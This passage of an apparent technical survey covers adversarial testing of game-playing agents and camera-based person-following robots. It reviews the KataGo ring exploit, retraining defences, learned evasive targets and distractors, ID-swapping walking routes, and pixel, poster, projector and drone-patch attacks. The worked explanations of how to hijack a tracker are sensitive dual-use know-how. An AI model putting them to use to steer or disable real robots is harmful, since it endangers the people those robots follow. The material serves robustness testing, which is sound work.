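Masking half a Go board makes no sense, so a different test is needed here to tell whether the opponent just plays well. Amateurs beat this opponent, the opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, so a single scale of playing strength can't explain the results. As a guide to KataGo's ordinary level, The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it 2–1 in July 2026 with a head start of two stones, and that many experts had thought even one win would be a success. A Go expert among Wang and colleagues studied the opponent's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help, and even won after giving the bot nine stones. Other people have since used the same trick against several other leading programs.

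The opponent transferred less well than its strategy did. Playing unchanged, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. The result with human players is more useful for testing robots, because a computer can find the behavior in simulation, and a person can then learn it from recordings and try it on the real machine.

### Retraining against the attack

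A natural defence is to retrain the victim against the opponent that beat it. When Gleave and colleagues did this with the runner in the game You Shall Not Pass, the learned blocker's win rate fell from 86% to about 10%, but the runner lost its ability to handle an ordinary blocker. Training against both kinds of blocker mostly restored that ability, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from just under half before retraining.

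Then they froze the repaired runners and trained new opponents, which won at least as often as the old one had. The new opponents won by lying down where the runner would trip over them, whereas the original had never touched its victim. Retraining had apparently stopped opponents from winning through the runner's observations, but not through physical contact. Such a repair might count as a success if the threat statement forbids contact.

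The results in Go are more troubling because the game has no physical obstacles to explain the victim's losses. KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with the dangerous ring. The opponent's win rate against the retrained program fell to 0 out of 50 games at 32 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained their opponent further against the new version, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a ring.

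*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) followed this up by testing three defences against newly trained opponents. The first was the developer's continuing training of the Go program on dangerous positions. The second was nine alternating rounds in which opponent and victim each trained against the other's latest version. The third was a vision transformer in place of the convolutional networks that strong Go programs had used.

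| Defence | Victim's visits per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 network | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 network | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All but one of these opponents used a variant of the ring. The exception, in the top row, tricked KataGo into giving away two stones for nothing. The variants differ in the ring's size and contents, but a human can defend against all of them equally easily. The retrained networks seem to have learned particular rings rather than the general concept of a ring.

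The defences did make attacks require more computation. After the nine rounds, one new opponent, trained with under 5% of the victim's training computation, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Winning 42% at 65,536 visits required an opponent trained with 26%. A claim of robustness therefore means little unless it is reported with the amount of computation used to train the opponent.

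Three of the intermediate victims in Tseng and colleagues' study looked fairly robust because the opponents trained against them did poorly. Those opponents had got stuck on a bad strategy, and the final opponent beat all three victims. A learned opponent that wins proves that a weakness exists. If it loses, the tester should repeat the search from different starting points before drawing any conclusion, because the loss shows only that this search failed.

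The percentages above are for old networks and do not apply to the strong new ones that the KataGo project added in March and April 2026. A defence should still be tested with an opponent trained against it.

### Defences that come with a proof

Because each repair leads to another attack, several researchers have looked for ways to train a victim that no opponent can exploit. One candidate from game theory is to train toward a Nash equilibrium. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this is a pair of policies from which neither side can gain by changing only its own. A victim that plays its half of the pair is guaranteed at least its equilibrium score against any opponent. In *PATROL*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) search for such a pair by keeping a small pool of policies for each side and always training each policy against the strongest current member of the other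 pool. They prove that this approaches an equilibrium if the estimate of how well each policy will do is accurate enough.

Guo and colleagues tested this training method on Gleave and colleagues' games, a simulated Pong, and StarCraft II. New opponents won less often against victims trained this way than against victims trained by self-play, except in four-legged sumo, where the difference was small. Guo and colleagues also report that alternating rounds of attack and repair may never converge, even in very simple games, which fits what happened in Go.

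The guarantee covers only the equilibrium score, which can be poor. In You Shall Not Pass, one side's policy won only 24% of games against its own counterpart, so even with the guarantee, that player may lose about three games in four. The proof also does not cover turn-based games such as Go, or games with more than two players, such as one with a robot, its target and a lookalike.

Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Adversarial Policies*, obtain a guarantee in another way, by letting the opponent learn much faster than the victim. The victim then always trains against an opponent that is close to the worst possible for its current policy, rather than one suited to an earlier version. They prove that the victim's policies are then, on average, as robust as any policy can be, within a margin that shrinks with more training. The proof applies to policies stored as a table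 with an entry for every state, and the training time grows with the number of states. A robot that takes even a small camera image has far too many possible states for such a table. In experiments on simulated sumo, the method also produced neural-network victims that were harder to exploit than those from self-play, but the proof does not cover neural networks.

In the same paper, Liu, Chakraborty and colleagues consider an opponent who controls the other player only part of the time, with probability ε at each step. They prove that such an opponent can change the victim's expected total reward by at most 2ε / (1 − γ)², when each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible total is 1 / (1 − γ) = 100. For an opponent in control for 1% of the steps, the bound is 2 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 200, which is more than the victim could ever lose. The bound falls below 100 only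 when the opponent controls fewer than one step in 200, and a person walking in front of a robot controls all of their own steps. The researchers acknowledge that the bound may be loose for γ close to 1. Their experiments on partial control are more informative. In simulated sumo, an opponent in control for a fifth of the time won as often as an unrestricted one while behaving much more normally, so looking for odd behavior is a weak defence.

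Work from 2025 and 2026 has not changed this situation much. Tseng and colleagues had suggested training against a population of different opponents, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests two such methods, League and PSRO. Both produced policies that were harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but a newly trained opponent eventually won more than half its games against every one of them. *GARIP* (2026) also trains a new opponent against each frozen policy. The most robust training method there varies from game to game, and in one board game it was plain self-play. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) offers guarantees, but against an opponent who alters the victim's input directly, which is a different threat.

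*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in cooperating teams, making just one member act at random severely raises the failure rate. Testers therefore need to compare an attack on a team with this random baseline. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations in which a policy fails instead of training an opponent to bring them about. This takes much less compute and could give a tester promising starting positions, but it doesn't show whether an opponent could get the victim into them.

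### When the victim aims its own camera

None of these victims chooses what to look at. The runner receives the blocker's joint positions whichever way it faces, Lim and Soh's robot always receives the human's position, and a Go program receives the whole board. A person-following robot receives only what is in front of its camera, which could make the attack weaker or stronger. An opponent has no influence while it is out of view, whereas Lim and Soh's loiterer could work from any corner of the room. But once the robot has turned toward the opponent, the robot's own movement can push the true target out of view. The win rates above don't show which effect is larger. The method also applies to a robot with a camera, but measuring the size of the effect requires tests on such robots, starting with targets and distractors that learn to mislead a tracker.

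Those tests have to begin in a simulator because training the opponent against a real robot would take too long. At ten decisions a second, Gleave and colleagues' 20 million steps would take 23 days of non-stop walking in front of the robot, and even Lim and Soh's 800,000 would take 22 hours. The learned opponent therefore has had far more practice than the person in the threat statement for the hall, who gets 20 runs. A tester can close that gap the way the Go expert did, by having a person study the simulated opponent's routes and then walk them within the limits the statement allows. If the robot still goes astray, the weakness does not depend on the simulator or on superhuman timing.

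## Testing a tracker with evasive targets and cooperating distractors

A tracker's simplest opponent is its own target. In *AD-VAT*, the two train against each other in simulation, with the tracker trying to keep the target in view and the target trying to escape. Previously, researchers had to write the target's path by hand, and a tracker trained on a few such paths could fail on others. "AD" stands for "asymmetric dueling". The duel is asymmetric because the target also receives the tracker's image and action, while the tracker has only its own camera. During training, the target must also predict the tracker's reward.

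Giving the target the exact negative of the tracker's reward can lead it to seek capture. *Learning Agile Locomotion via Adversarial Training* (2020) describes a four-legged robot that learns to chase simpler ones. When an escaping robot received the negative of the chaser's reward, it ran straight at the chaser. It lost reward at every step until capture ended the episode, so getting caught early minimized its total loss. The paper instead rewards the escaping robot for how much its distance from the chaser has grown since the previous step.

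Rewarding distance creates a different problem for a tracker with a camera. Once the target is out of view, it can keep gaining reward by walking away, while the tracker sees only an empty room and learns little. AD-VAT avoids this with a partial zero-sum reward. Near the tracker, the target gains whatever the tracker loses, but beyond the tracker's range, the target loses reward as it moves farther away. The target therefore does best by staying close and being hard to follow. *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games* (2025) uses a bounded arena for the same purpose. Its evading drone gets a bonus for each step it survives and is penalized for leaving the arena. It gains nothing if the pursuer flies out of bounds, so the reward doesn't encourage it to lure the pursuer out, which is the behavior someone testing for steering would want to reward.

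The journal version of *AD-VAT* (2021) introduced AD-VAT+, which adds more varied simulated surroundings and a second training stage for scenes with obstacles. The published code, *active tracking rl*, lets a tester load a trained escaping target and run it against a different tracker.

### An escape that depends on the tracker's movements

*Enhancing Continuous Control of Mobile Robots for End-to-End Visual Active Tracking* used a target trained by this duelling method to compare AD-VAT+ with the paper's own tracker, C-VAT. Each tracker followed the target for 250 steps in 20 simulated runs. The score ranges from 0 to 1 and averages how well the tracker maintained its distance from the target and kept the target centred.

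| Tracker | Score, randomly moving target | Score, escaping target | Steps with escaping target in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-VAT+ | 0.77 | 0.43 | 58% |
| C-VAT | 0.97 | 0.80 | 90% |
| Scripted controller with the target's true position | 0.88 | 0.52 | 71% |

AD-VAT+ chooses among seven actions, which let it turn while moving forward but not while moving backward. From watching the runs, the researchers concluded that the target had learned to exploit this gap. If a target comes close and slips to one side, the tracker has to back away and turn. AD-VAT+ can correct only its distance or its angle in each step, and the other error grows in the meantime. C-VAT sets its speed and turning rate separately, so it can back away and turn at the same time.

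C-VAT had trained only on targets that stood still, whereas AD-VAT+ had practised against an opponent that was trying to escape. The range of available movements may therefore have mattered more than adversarial practice, although the two trackers differ in other ways and C-VAT also did better against ordinary targets. The target had learned to evade a different tracker in the duelling training and had never practised against C-VAT, so C-VAT's score of 0.80 gives little idea of how it would do against a target trained to evade it.

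A reference follower used to decide which failures are due to the motors has to follow well and have the same set of movements as the victim. The scripted controller knew exactly where the target was and still did much worse than C-VAT. It turns gently when the target is near the centre of the view, and it moves forward or back only when the target is within 10 degrees of the centre. The researchers wrote it to provide useful examples early in training and did not mean it to be optimal. If a tester excluded every route on which such a controller loses the target, the test would leave out routes that a camera-based tracker can handle.

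### Adding people who help the target escape

A lone target can evade the tracker but cannot give it someone else to follow, so Zhong and colleagues added distractors that cooperate with the target. Their game has a tracker, a target and up to four distractors, and the distractors all share one policy.

The rewards depend on where each player stands relative to the tracker. Let ρ be a player's distance from the tracker and θ the player's angle from the direction in which the tracker faces. The target's proper place is at distance ρ* and angle θ*. Zhong and colleagues measure how far a player is from that place by

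d = |ρ − ρ*| / ρmax + |θ − θ*| / θmax

where ρmax and θmax put distance and angle on a common scale. The rewards at each step are:

- tracker: r₁ = 1 − d(tracker, target)
- target: r₂ = −r₁
- each distractor: r₃ = r₂ − d(tracker, distractor)

Take ρ* = 2.5 metres, ρmax = 5 metres, θ* = 0 and θmax = 45 degrees, which are illustrative values. The target is 4 metres away and 30 degrees to the side, so d = 1.5/5 + 30/45 = 0.97. The tracker earns 0.03 and the target −0.03. A distractor's reward depends on where it stands:

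| Distractor's position | Its d | Its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 m away, straight ahead | 0 | −0.03 |
| 2.5 m away, 15° to the side | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| 4 m away, 30° to the side, next to the target | 0.97 | −1.00 |
| 6 m away, 40° to the side | 1.59 | −1.62 |

The distractor gets the most reward in the centre of the view, where the target should be. Suppose the tracker starts following the distractor, and the true target drifts to 5 metres and 60 degrees. The target's d rises to 0.5 + 1.33 = 1.83, so the tracker's reward falls to −0.83 and the target's rises to +0.83. The distractor also gets +0.83 wherever it walks, because the tracker turns and moves to keep it in the centre.

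If the distractors only shared the target's reward, one standing in a far corner would earn as much as the one that had drawn the tracker away. The individual penalty helps identify which distractors contributed, but only roughly, because it is based on their positions and not on whom the tracker is following. A distractor that stands in the centre of the view without affecting the tracker also avoids the penalty. To show diversion, a tester should record whether the tracker keeps following the distractor after it and the target separate.

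Any player that collides also loses 1 point. When Zhong and colleagues removed this penalty, the distractors surrounded the tracker and physically blocked it instead of trying to confuse it with their appearance. The same would probably happen in a test of a person-following robot if the threat statement forbids standing in the robot's path but the simulator doesn't enforce that rule.

In the game, the opponents receive everyone's exact position and the tracker's latest action, and the target works with them. The stranger in the hall has neither advantage, and the real target there leaves by another exit. A tester could test that case by sending the target along ordinary routes and training only the distractor, with the same reward. This still would not test whether the distractor can lead the tracker somewhere, because Zhong and colleagues' rewards do not depend on where the tracker ends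 up.

### Training a tracker inside the game

Learning this game directly from camera images is slow and unstable, so Zhong and colleagues split the training into two stages. First, all the players learn from exact positions. They play one another for 2 million interactions, and the researchers save the target's and distractors' networks every 50,000 interactions. The position-based tracker then practises for another 500,000 interactions against opponents drawn from all the saved networks.

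To see how the opponents developed, Zhong and colleagues tested versions from seven points in the first training stage against two passive trackers, DiMP and ATOM, each paired with a simple motion controller. With more training, the distractors appeared in the tracker's view more often and both trackers succeeded less often. The fully trained position-based tracker still kept up with its target in at least 98% of episodes. It chose from the same kinds of movement as the camera-based trackers, so the opponents did not win by outrunning the robot. This tracker is a much better reference follower than the scripted controller in the C-VAT tests, though it had practised against opponents of this kind.

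In the second stage, the position-based tracker teaches a camera-based tracker, the student. As in Lee and colleagues' training, the student chooses the movements and the teacher supplies the right action for each situation. Training brings the student's action probabilities closer to the teacher's. The target and distractors come from different points in the saved collection, so the student meets both clumsy and skilled opponents.

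The student was then tested in a plain room with distractors that walked to random places and ignored the tracker. An episode counts as a success if the tracker follows the target for all 500 steps.

| Tracker | No distractors | Two distractors | Four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMP with a controller | 100% | 59% | 26% |
| ATOM with a controller | 94% | 63% | 38% |
| AD-VAT | 100% | 50% | 16% |
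| AD-VAT trained with two random distractors | 100% | 35% | 18% |
| Zhong and colleagues' student | 100% | 76% | 54% |
| Position-based teacher | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With four distractors, the student collected 0.61 of the teacher's reward and ATOM collected 0.25. The student mostly failed when distractors surrounded it and either hid the target completely or blocked the way. It also performed best in two more realistic scenes with characters it had never seen. In a simulated car park, the target and both distractors looked identical, so a tracker had to keep track of where the target had been. The student succeeded in 39% of episodes there, compared with 25% for ATOM.

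### Why random distractors taught so little

The fourth row of the table comes from an attempt at a simpler solution. Zhong and colleagues retrained both AD-VAT and Luo and colleagues' tracker with two distractors that walked at random. Against four distractors, AD-VAT's success rate rose from 16% to 18%, and the other tracker's fell from 23% to 15%. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so both changes could be due to chance. Zhong and colleagues' explanation is that distractors walking at random seldom confuse the tracker. To do so, they have to cross close in front of the target or leave its side at the right moment, which they do only by accident.

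They conclude that adding random moving distractors to training is useless, but another of their experiments complicates this. They trained versions of the student, each missing one part of the method, and tested them in the room with four random distractors and in a setting with a target and two distractors that had learned to play against a tracker.

| How the student trained | Success, four random distractors | Success, learned target and two learned distractors |
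|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54% | 44% |
| Random target and distractors instead of learned ones | 53% | 8% |
| Learned opponents, but no teacher | 22% | 40% |
| No attention mechanism | 27% | 32% |

(The attention mechanism uses recent frames to emphasise the part of the image where the target should be.)

The student in the second row practised only with random distractors and handled them as well as the full version did. So a tracker can learn something from random distractors if a teacher provides the right action at every step. But this practice did not prepare the student for opponents that had learned to mislead a tracker. Zhong and colleagues infer that it had adapted to one particular way of moving. A student trained without a teacher nearly matched the full version against learned opponents but did badly against random distractors.

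In the first two rows, the two trackers look equally good when tested with random bystanders, but against learned opponents one succeeds more than five times as often as the other. A high success rate in a simulated crowd is therefore poor evidence that a tracker will withstand someone trying to mislead it.

The comparison somewhat favours the full method, because it had trained against saved versions of the same family of opponents and the other student had not. Lim and Soh's box-carrying robot, by contrast, became much more robust just from training with a human who wandered more widely, but it only had to learn that the human's position was irrelevant. A tracker cannot ignore people, since one of them is its target, and its useful training comes from brief moments when two people are hard to tell apart.

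### Attacking frozen trackers

For a fairer test, Zhong and colleagues froze four trackers (DiMP, ATOM, AD-VAT and their student) and trained a separate target and two distractors against each for 100,000 interactions, repeating each attack with three random seeds. All four trackers collected less reward as the opponents learned, though the student earned more than the others most of the time. DiMP and ATOM had averaged 204 and 193 per episode with two random distractors, but ended with rewards between −60 and −100. Apart from collision penalties, a negative total means that the target's average d was above 1. In the earlier illustrative example, a target at the right distance but 45 degrees off centre has a d of exactly 1.

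At ten decisions a second, 100,000 interactions would take less than three hours. But these interactions only adapted the opponents to a particular tracker. The opponents were already skilled from 2 million interactions in the first training stage. A tester who starts with untrained opponents would probably need far more than 100,000.

The short search also limits what we can conclude from the student's result. The student trained from images for 2 million steps, twenty times as many as the opponents had to adapt to it. It did better than the other trackers under a brief attack, but a longer one might have found more weaknesses, as happened with the defended Go programs.

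The opponents also learned a trick that a person could understand and copy. The target turned on the spot while the distractors circled it and hid it from view. Then one distractor walked off, and the two-stage trackers followed it instead of staying with the target. Zhong and colleagues point out that these trackers keep no long-term record of the target's appearance and cannot estimate where a hidden target is. When the target disappears, the trackers treat whoever is visible as the target.

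This attack diverts the tracker, but Zhong and colleagues did not show whether the distractor could also have led it to a chosen place, because they measured only how well the tracker followed its proper target. The attack also relies on the target standing still and turning while others hide it, so it would suit someone trying to escape a robot that is following them. A stranger trying to take a robot away from its owner would have to wait for the owner to stop in a crowd.

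### Taking over an identity by walking

A person can exploit another weakness without any training. Many cameras use a multi-object tracker, which puts a box around every person in the image and gives each an identity number. To keep the numbers correct, the tracker relies mostly on predicting where each person's box will be in the next frame, assuming the person keeps moving at about the same speed. It then matches the new boxes to the predictions so that the total mismatch is as small as possible.

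*Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory* (Wang, Man and colleagues, 2025) showed that this rule can swap two people's ID numbers. Suppose a target and an opponent are walking along a line, and the software compares their positions in metres. It predicts the target at 4.9 and the opponent, who has been hurrying from behind, at 5.3. But the opponent slows sharply and is at 4.6, while the target is at 5.2. Keeping the ID numbers gives a mismatch of |5.2 − 4.9| + |4.6 − 5.3| = 1.0. Swapping them gives |5.2 − 5.3| + |4.6 − 4.9| = 0.4. The software picks the smaller total, so it swaps the ID numbers. Real trackers compare how much boxes overlap, and some also compare appearance, but the principle is the same. The swap happens because the opponent moved in a way the software did not predict, even though the image and the boxes are correct.

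In simulation, Wang and colleagues had the opponent use full knowledge of a tracker called SORT to continuously compute its next step. The tracker swapped the ID numbers in 100% of runs. The same routes caused swaps in 45% to 93% of runs against five other trackers. Pedestrians whose paths crossed at random caused swaps in at most 16% of runs. The simulated opponents could move at up to 3.5 metres per second, a running pace, and needed to know the camera's position and angle.

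The researchers then tried simplified versions of the movements themselves, without computer guidance. In the trials below, a rooftop camera filmed two people on a terrace. Each cell gives the success rate of the deliberate attempts, followed by the rate of accidental mix-ups when two people crossed paths.

| Tracker | Similar clothes | Different clothes |
|---|---|---|
| SORT | 30% / 8% | 32.5% / 6% |
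| ByteTrack | 40% / 12% | 30% / 8% |
| Deep OC-SORT | 45% / 14% | 22.5% / 10% |
| BoT-SORT | 6.5% / 4% | 5% / 2% |
| StrongSORT | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

For most of these trackers, deliberate attempts to cause a mix-up succeeded clearly more often than mix-ups happened by accident. The comparison matters more for DeepSORT, another tracker the researchers tried. Deliberate attempts seemed to work best against it, succeeding 50% to 75% of the time, but it also mixed up people in similar clothes by accident 35% to 40% of the time. Clothing made little difference to SORT, which uses only movement, and more to Deep OC-SORT, which also compares appearance. StrongSORT resisted every attempt filmed from the rooftop but failed in 15% of attempts filmed from a car, when the two people wore similar clothes and walked parallel to the car's direction of travel.

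The simulated and real success rates measure slightly different things. Success in simulation required the two people to exchange numbers and keep them, while in the real trials it was enough for one person's number to pass to the other, in either direction. An opponent who wants a robot to follow them needs the target's number, while someone escaping surveillance wants to pass their own number to a bystander. The real rates count both outcomes, so a particular opponent's chance of getting the one they want may be lower.

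This was also an open-loop test, because the cameras either stayed still or travelled with a car, and none moved in response to a mix-up. If a following robot used one of these trackers to decide which box to pass to its controller, a swapped number would turn the robot toward the wrong person. The robot's own turning also shifts every box in the image, which might make the predictions worse and swaps easier, but Wang and colleagues did not test this. An experiment on a real robot would need only two people, a floor with marked routes, and a record of whom the robot follows afterwards.

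### How newer trackers compare

The scores of DiMP, ATOM and AD-VAT are now out of date. In *Instance-level Visual Active Tracking with Occlusion-Aware Planning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare trackers on three simulated maps with distractors. Their tracker, OA-VAT, succeeds in 93% of episodes on average, and TrackVLA in 91%. They list Zhong and colleagues' student at 48% and DiMP at 27%.

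The gap is large, but there are two reasons to treat the comparison with caution. The older trackers' results on the ComplexRoom map are identical to those Zhong and colleagues published for their plain room with four distractors, so the old and new trackers may not have been tested in the same room. The row labelled AD-VAT+ also repeats Zhong and colleagues' figures for AD-VAT with random distractors, which they called "AD-VAT+". This is a different tracker from the 2021 journal method and the one that lost to the escaping target in the C-VAT tests, although they share the name.

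More importantly, none of the distractors in Sun and colleagues' tests learned to mislead the tracker. Two trackers tested by Zhong and colleagues scored nearly the same in a random crowd (54% and 53%), but 44% and 8% against learned opponents. OA-VAT's 93% therefore doesn't show whether it would score high or low against an opponent trained to defeat it.

OA-VAT addresses the gaps behind the circling trick. It compares people with a stored description of the target, estimates where a hidden target has gone, and plans a path around obstacles. But some of these parts give an opponent something new to attack. During tracking, OA-VAT keeps blending the appearance of whoever is inside its box into the stored description, which raised average success from 82% to 93% in Sun and colleagues' tests. But if the box settles on a distractor while the target is hidden, the description will gradually come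 to fit the distractor. OA-VAT also estimates a hidden target's position by continuing its recent motion, much like the predictions that Wang and colleagues' walkers exploited. A target that changes direction behind a screen of people might therefore send the robot to the wrong side. Neither weakness has been demonstrated, but both would be sensible starting points for a learned opponent.

Such a test need not take much computing time. OA-VAT, whose code is public, processes 35 images a second on one graphics card, so 100,000 interactions would take about 50 minutes, plus time to run the simulator and train the opponents. TrackVLA runs at about 10 images a second and would need just under three hours, but Sun and colleagues could not obtain its trained network or training code. An outside tester without either could not train an opponent directly against TrackVLA, and would have to train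 one against another tracker and hope that it also worked against TrackVLA.

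## Testing followers with printed patterns

The walkers and distractors in those tests looked like ordinary people and misled the tracker by where they went. An opponent can also change what the camera sees, with a poster, a projected image or a pattern on something they carry. The threat statement for the hall forbids patterns. A tester who allows them has to state how large the pattern may be, who or what carries it, and whether the opponent had access to the victim's network when computing it.

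Many published attacks use recorded video, where a pattern cannot turn the camera and thereby move itself out of view. The results therefore do not show where a robot would have gone.

### How a box drifts off its target

Most passive trackers search only a small part of each image. As *Temporally-Transferable Perturbations* (Nakka and Salzmann, 2020) describes, the tracker usually keeps a crop of the target from the first frame, called the template, and compares it with a region around where it last found the target. Most trackers also give lower scores to candidate boxes that are far from the middle of that region or differ a lot in size from the previous box.

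These rules guard against sudden errors but let slow ones accumulate, because if the box is slightly off, the next search starts from the wrong place. Suppose the search region is 200 pixels wide, the person is 60 pixels wide, and something shifts the box 3 pixels to the right in every frame. After 44 frames, or about a second and a half at 30 frames a second, the person is entirely outside the region. The tracker then cannot find the person even if the disturbance stops.

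A controller like Luo and colleagues' turns the camera to follow this drift. In an image 640 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a 3-pixel shift is about 0.28 degrees. The controller turns right to recentre the box, the next shift puts it off centre again, and the camera keeps turning at about 8 degrees a second. The person slides from the centre of the picture to the left edge in under four seconds, while someone watching the video feed would see the box stay in the middle.

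Nakka and Salzmann caused such drift by altering pixels inside the system. They trained a network that takes the template and a direction and returns a faint pattern that changes no pixel by more than 16 of 256 brightness levels. They prepared one pattern for each of 12 directions and, in each frame, added the one that pointed closest to where they wanted the box to go next. They tested this on OTB100, a standard collection of recorded videos. When the box had to move 3 pixels per frame along both axes, it was within 20 pixels of the planned path in 53.7% of frames. When it had to follow the real target at an offset of 80 pixels along both axes, the figure was 45.6%.

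Pushing the box too far at once makes the attack less effective. One version of the attack had no planned path and aimed only to make the tracker lose its target. Without the attack, the tracker located the target to within 20 pixels in about 91% of frames. Pushing the box four cells away on the tracker's 25-by-25 grid lowered this to 18.3%, but pushing it ten cells away lowered it only to 28.7%. Nakka and Salzmann attribute the difference to the penalty for distance from the centre.

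Some trackers can recover from drift by searching more widely. One that Nakka and Salzmann tested expands its search region to 850 by 850 pixels when its confidence falls below 0.8. This doesn't help if the tracker is confident about the wrong place, and an attacker can try to cause this. The wider search slows the tracker, but under the stronger version of the attack the tracker ran at its normal speed, so it probably seldom widened its search.

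How well the patterns worked depended heavily on the tracker's design. They worked on close relatives of the tracker that Nakka and Salzmann had used to compute them. SiamFC, an older design, still correctly located the target in 74.7% of frames, down from 76.2%.

### Posters, projectors and recorded video

*Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking* (Wiyatno and Xu, 2019) describes a poster that attacks a tracker from outside its software. When the target passes in front of the poster, the tracker locks onto the poster and the target gets away. To make the poster work from different viewpoints, Wiyatno and Xu used expectation over transformation. This method generates many random views of the pattern, at different angles and in different light, and improves the average result across them. Posters computed in simulated scenes also worked against real cameras and robots.

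A poster can draw a following robot only as far as the wall it hangs on. Once the tracking box has settled on the poster, the robot would stop at its usual following distance. That could still count as leading the robot if the tester had specified that wall as the destination beforehand.

Muller, Man and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Hijacking Attacks against Object Trackers*, used a projector instead. Their method, AttrackZone, achieved its goals in 92% of attempts across digital and physical tests, and took between 0.3 and 3 seconds on average. They describe consequences such as vehicle collisions and pedestrians entering restricted areas unnoticed. Projection needs a nearby flat surface and suitable lighting, so it is poorly suited to use against drones outdoors. *FlyTrap* adds that the systems attacked with posters and projectors did not control their distance from the target, so neither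 attack had to account for a camera moving closer.

Many trackers now keep a memory of the target, which attackers can also exploit. In *Distractors are the Real Enemy*, Gebremedhin, Alansari and colleagues (2026) attacked SAM2, a network that follows an object the user marks in the first frame and stores how it looks in later frames. Their method looks for background regions that SAM2 might confuse with the target, then alters pixels to strengthen those regions and weaken the target. They had full access to the network and tested the attack only on recorded video.

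| Images altered | Tracking quality (0 to 1) | Tracker drifted off the target | Tracker wrongly reported the target absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.836 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| All, with the same change | 0.420 | 10.8% | 15.8% |
| First only | 0.076 | 9.3% | 65.7% |

Altering the first image alone did the most damage, even though the changes were half as strong. The error enters SAM2's memory and persists through the clean images that follow. A robot that relies on such a tracker would be most vulnerable when its operator marks the person to follow.

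Most of that damage would not steer a robot, however, because a robot has nothing to follow when its tracker reports the target absent. The robot would follow something else only if the tracker drifted to another object, and Gebremedhin and colleagues did not choose that object in advance. Their attack also worked on trackers it was not computed for, but those were variants of SAM2 with the same underlying network, so this is weak evidence that it would work on unrelated systems.

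Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility*, found a weakness in drone trackers that save computation by skipping some of their layers. A small part of the network, called a gate, computes a score g(x) from the current features x and runs the next layer only if the score exceeds a threshold. If two inputs lie a distance 2ε apart on either side of the threshold, only one goes through the layer, so their outputs differ by some amount D however close the inputs are. The ratio D / 2ε therefore grows without limit as ε shrinks, and a tiny change to the image can cause a large change in the result.

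This argument applies to any network with such gates, but it takes experiments to show how often real images come close enough to a threshold to matter. Liang and colleagues changed pixels by at most 2.5% of the brightness range and flipped 89.3% of the gates from the sixth layer onward in a tracker called AVTrack. On one set of drone videos, its precision fell from 84.3% to 16.1%, whereas random noise lowered it only to 82.3%. When they left the gates out of the attack's objective, precision fell only to 52.7%. LGTrack, which has gates on just three layers, kept a precision of 47.7% under the full attack.

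These results come from six collections of recorded drone video, and the attacks aimed to make the tracker lose its target, not to steer it to a chosen destination. A tester with a simulator can go further by altering each rendered image before it reaches the tracker and letting the tracker's output move the robot. Liang and colleagues' method is fast enough for this, since the tracker still processes 62.5 images a second under attack. Gebremedhin and colleagues' attack on every image is less suitable because it requires the whole video in advance. One version of their first-image attack uses only that image, so it would work in a closed loop without modification. It lowered tracking quality to 0.131, nearly as far as the version in the table.

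### A drone that tries to lead another drone

A moving pattern can stay in a moving camera's view. In *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues (2023) attached printed patches to a small drone and tried to use it to lead another drone away from the person that drone was following.

The victim drone ran PULP-Frontnet, a public network that takes a 160 by 96 pixel image and estimates the person's position relative to the drone and which way they face. The drone then flies to a point that keeps the person centred. The network uses no bounding box or search region, so the patch can't rely on slow drift and has to change the position estimate directly.

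Hanfeld and colleagues began with a list of false positions, such as one metre ahead and one metre to the side. They then used the network's gradient to compute several patches, along with the place and size at which each patch should appear in the image to produce each false position. One patch need not serve every position. If L₁ and L₂ are the errors of two patches for the same position, the program minimises the weighted average

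E = (L₁e^(−L₁) + L₂e^(−L₂)) / (e^(−L₁) + e^(−L₂))

which gives more weight to the patch with the smaller error. With errors of 0.2 and 1.0, the weights are 0.69 and 0.31, and E is 0.45. The better patch therefore gets most of the further improvement for that position, and the patches come to specialise.

In flight, the attacker's program calculates where the victim would fly for each usable pair of patch and false position if the network output exactly that false position. It picks the pair that brings the victim closest to the desired point, moves the attacking drone to the matching place in the victim's view, and turns the drone so that the chosen patch faces the camera.

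On recorded images, three patches gave much better control than one, but five were only slightly better than three. Some false positions were harder to produce than others, especially those rare in the network's training images. People in these images mostly stood on one side, and the patches had more trouble making the network report a person on the other. An attacker may therefore find it easier to lead a victim toward places where people often appeared in its training images.

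The flights used two patches, one on each side of the attacking drone, and five false positions. The desired path was a smooth side-to-side curve within half a metre of its midpoint, at a fixed height and forward position.

| Present in the flight space | Victim's average distance from the desired path |
|---|---|
| Person only | 0.57 m |
| Attacking drone only | 0.47 m |
| Person and attacking drone | 0.34 m |

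The error is lowest in the flight where a real person competes for the victim's attention, which should be the hardest case. Hanfeld and colleagues explain that in the second half of that flight, the person distracted the victim from the attacker, and the person's route happened to bring the victim closer to the desired path. Some of the improvement was therefore due to the person.

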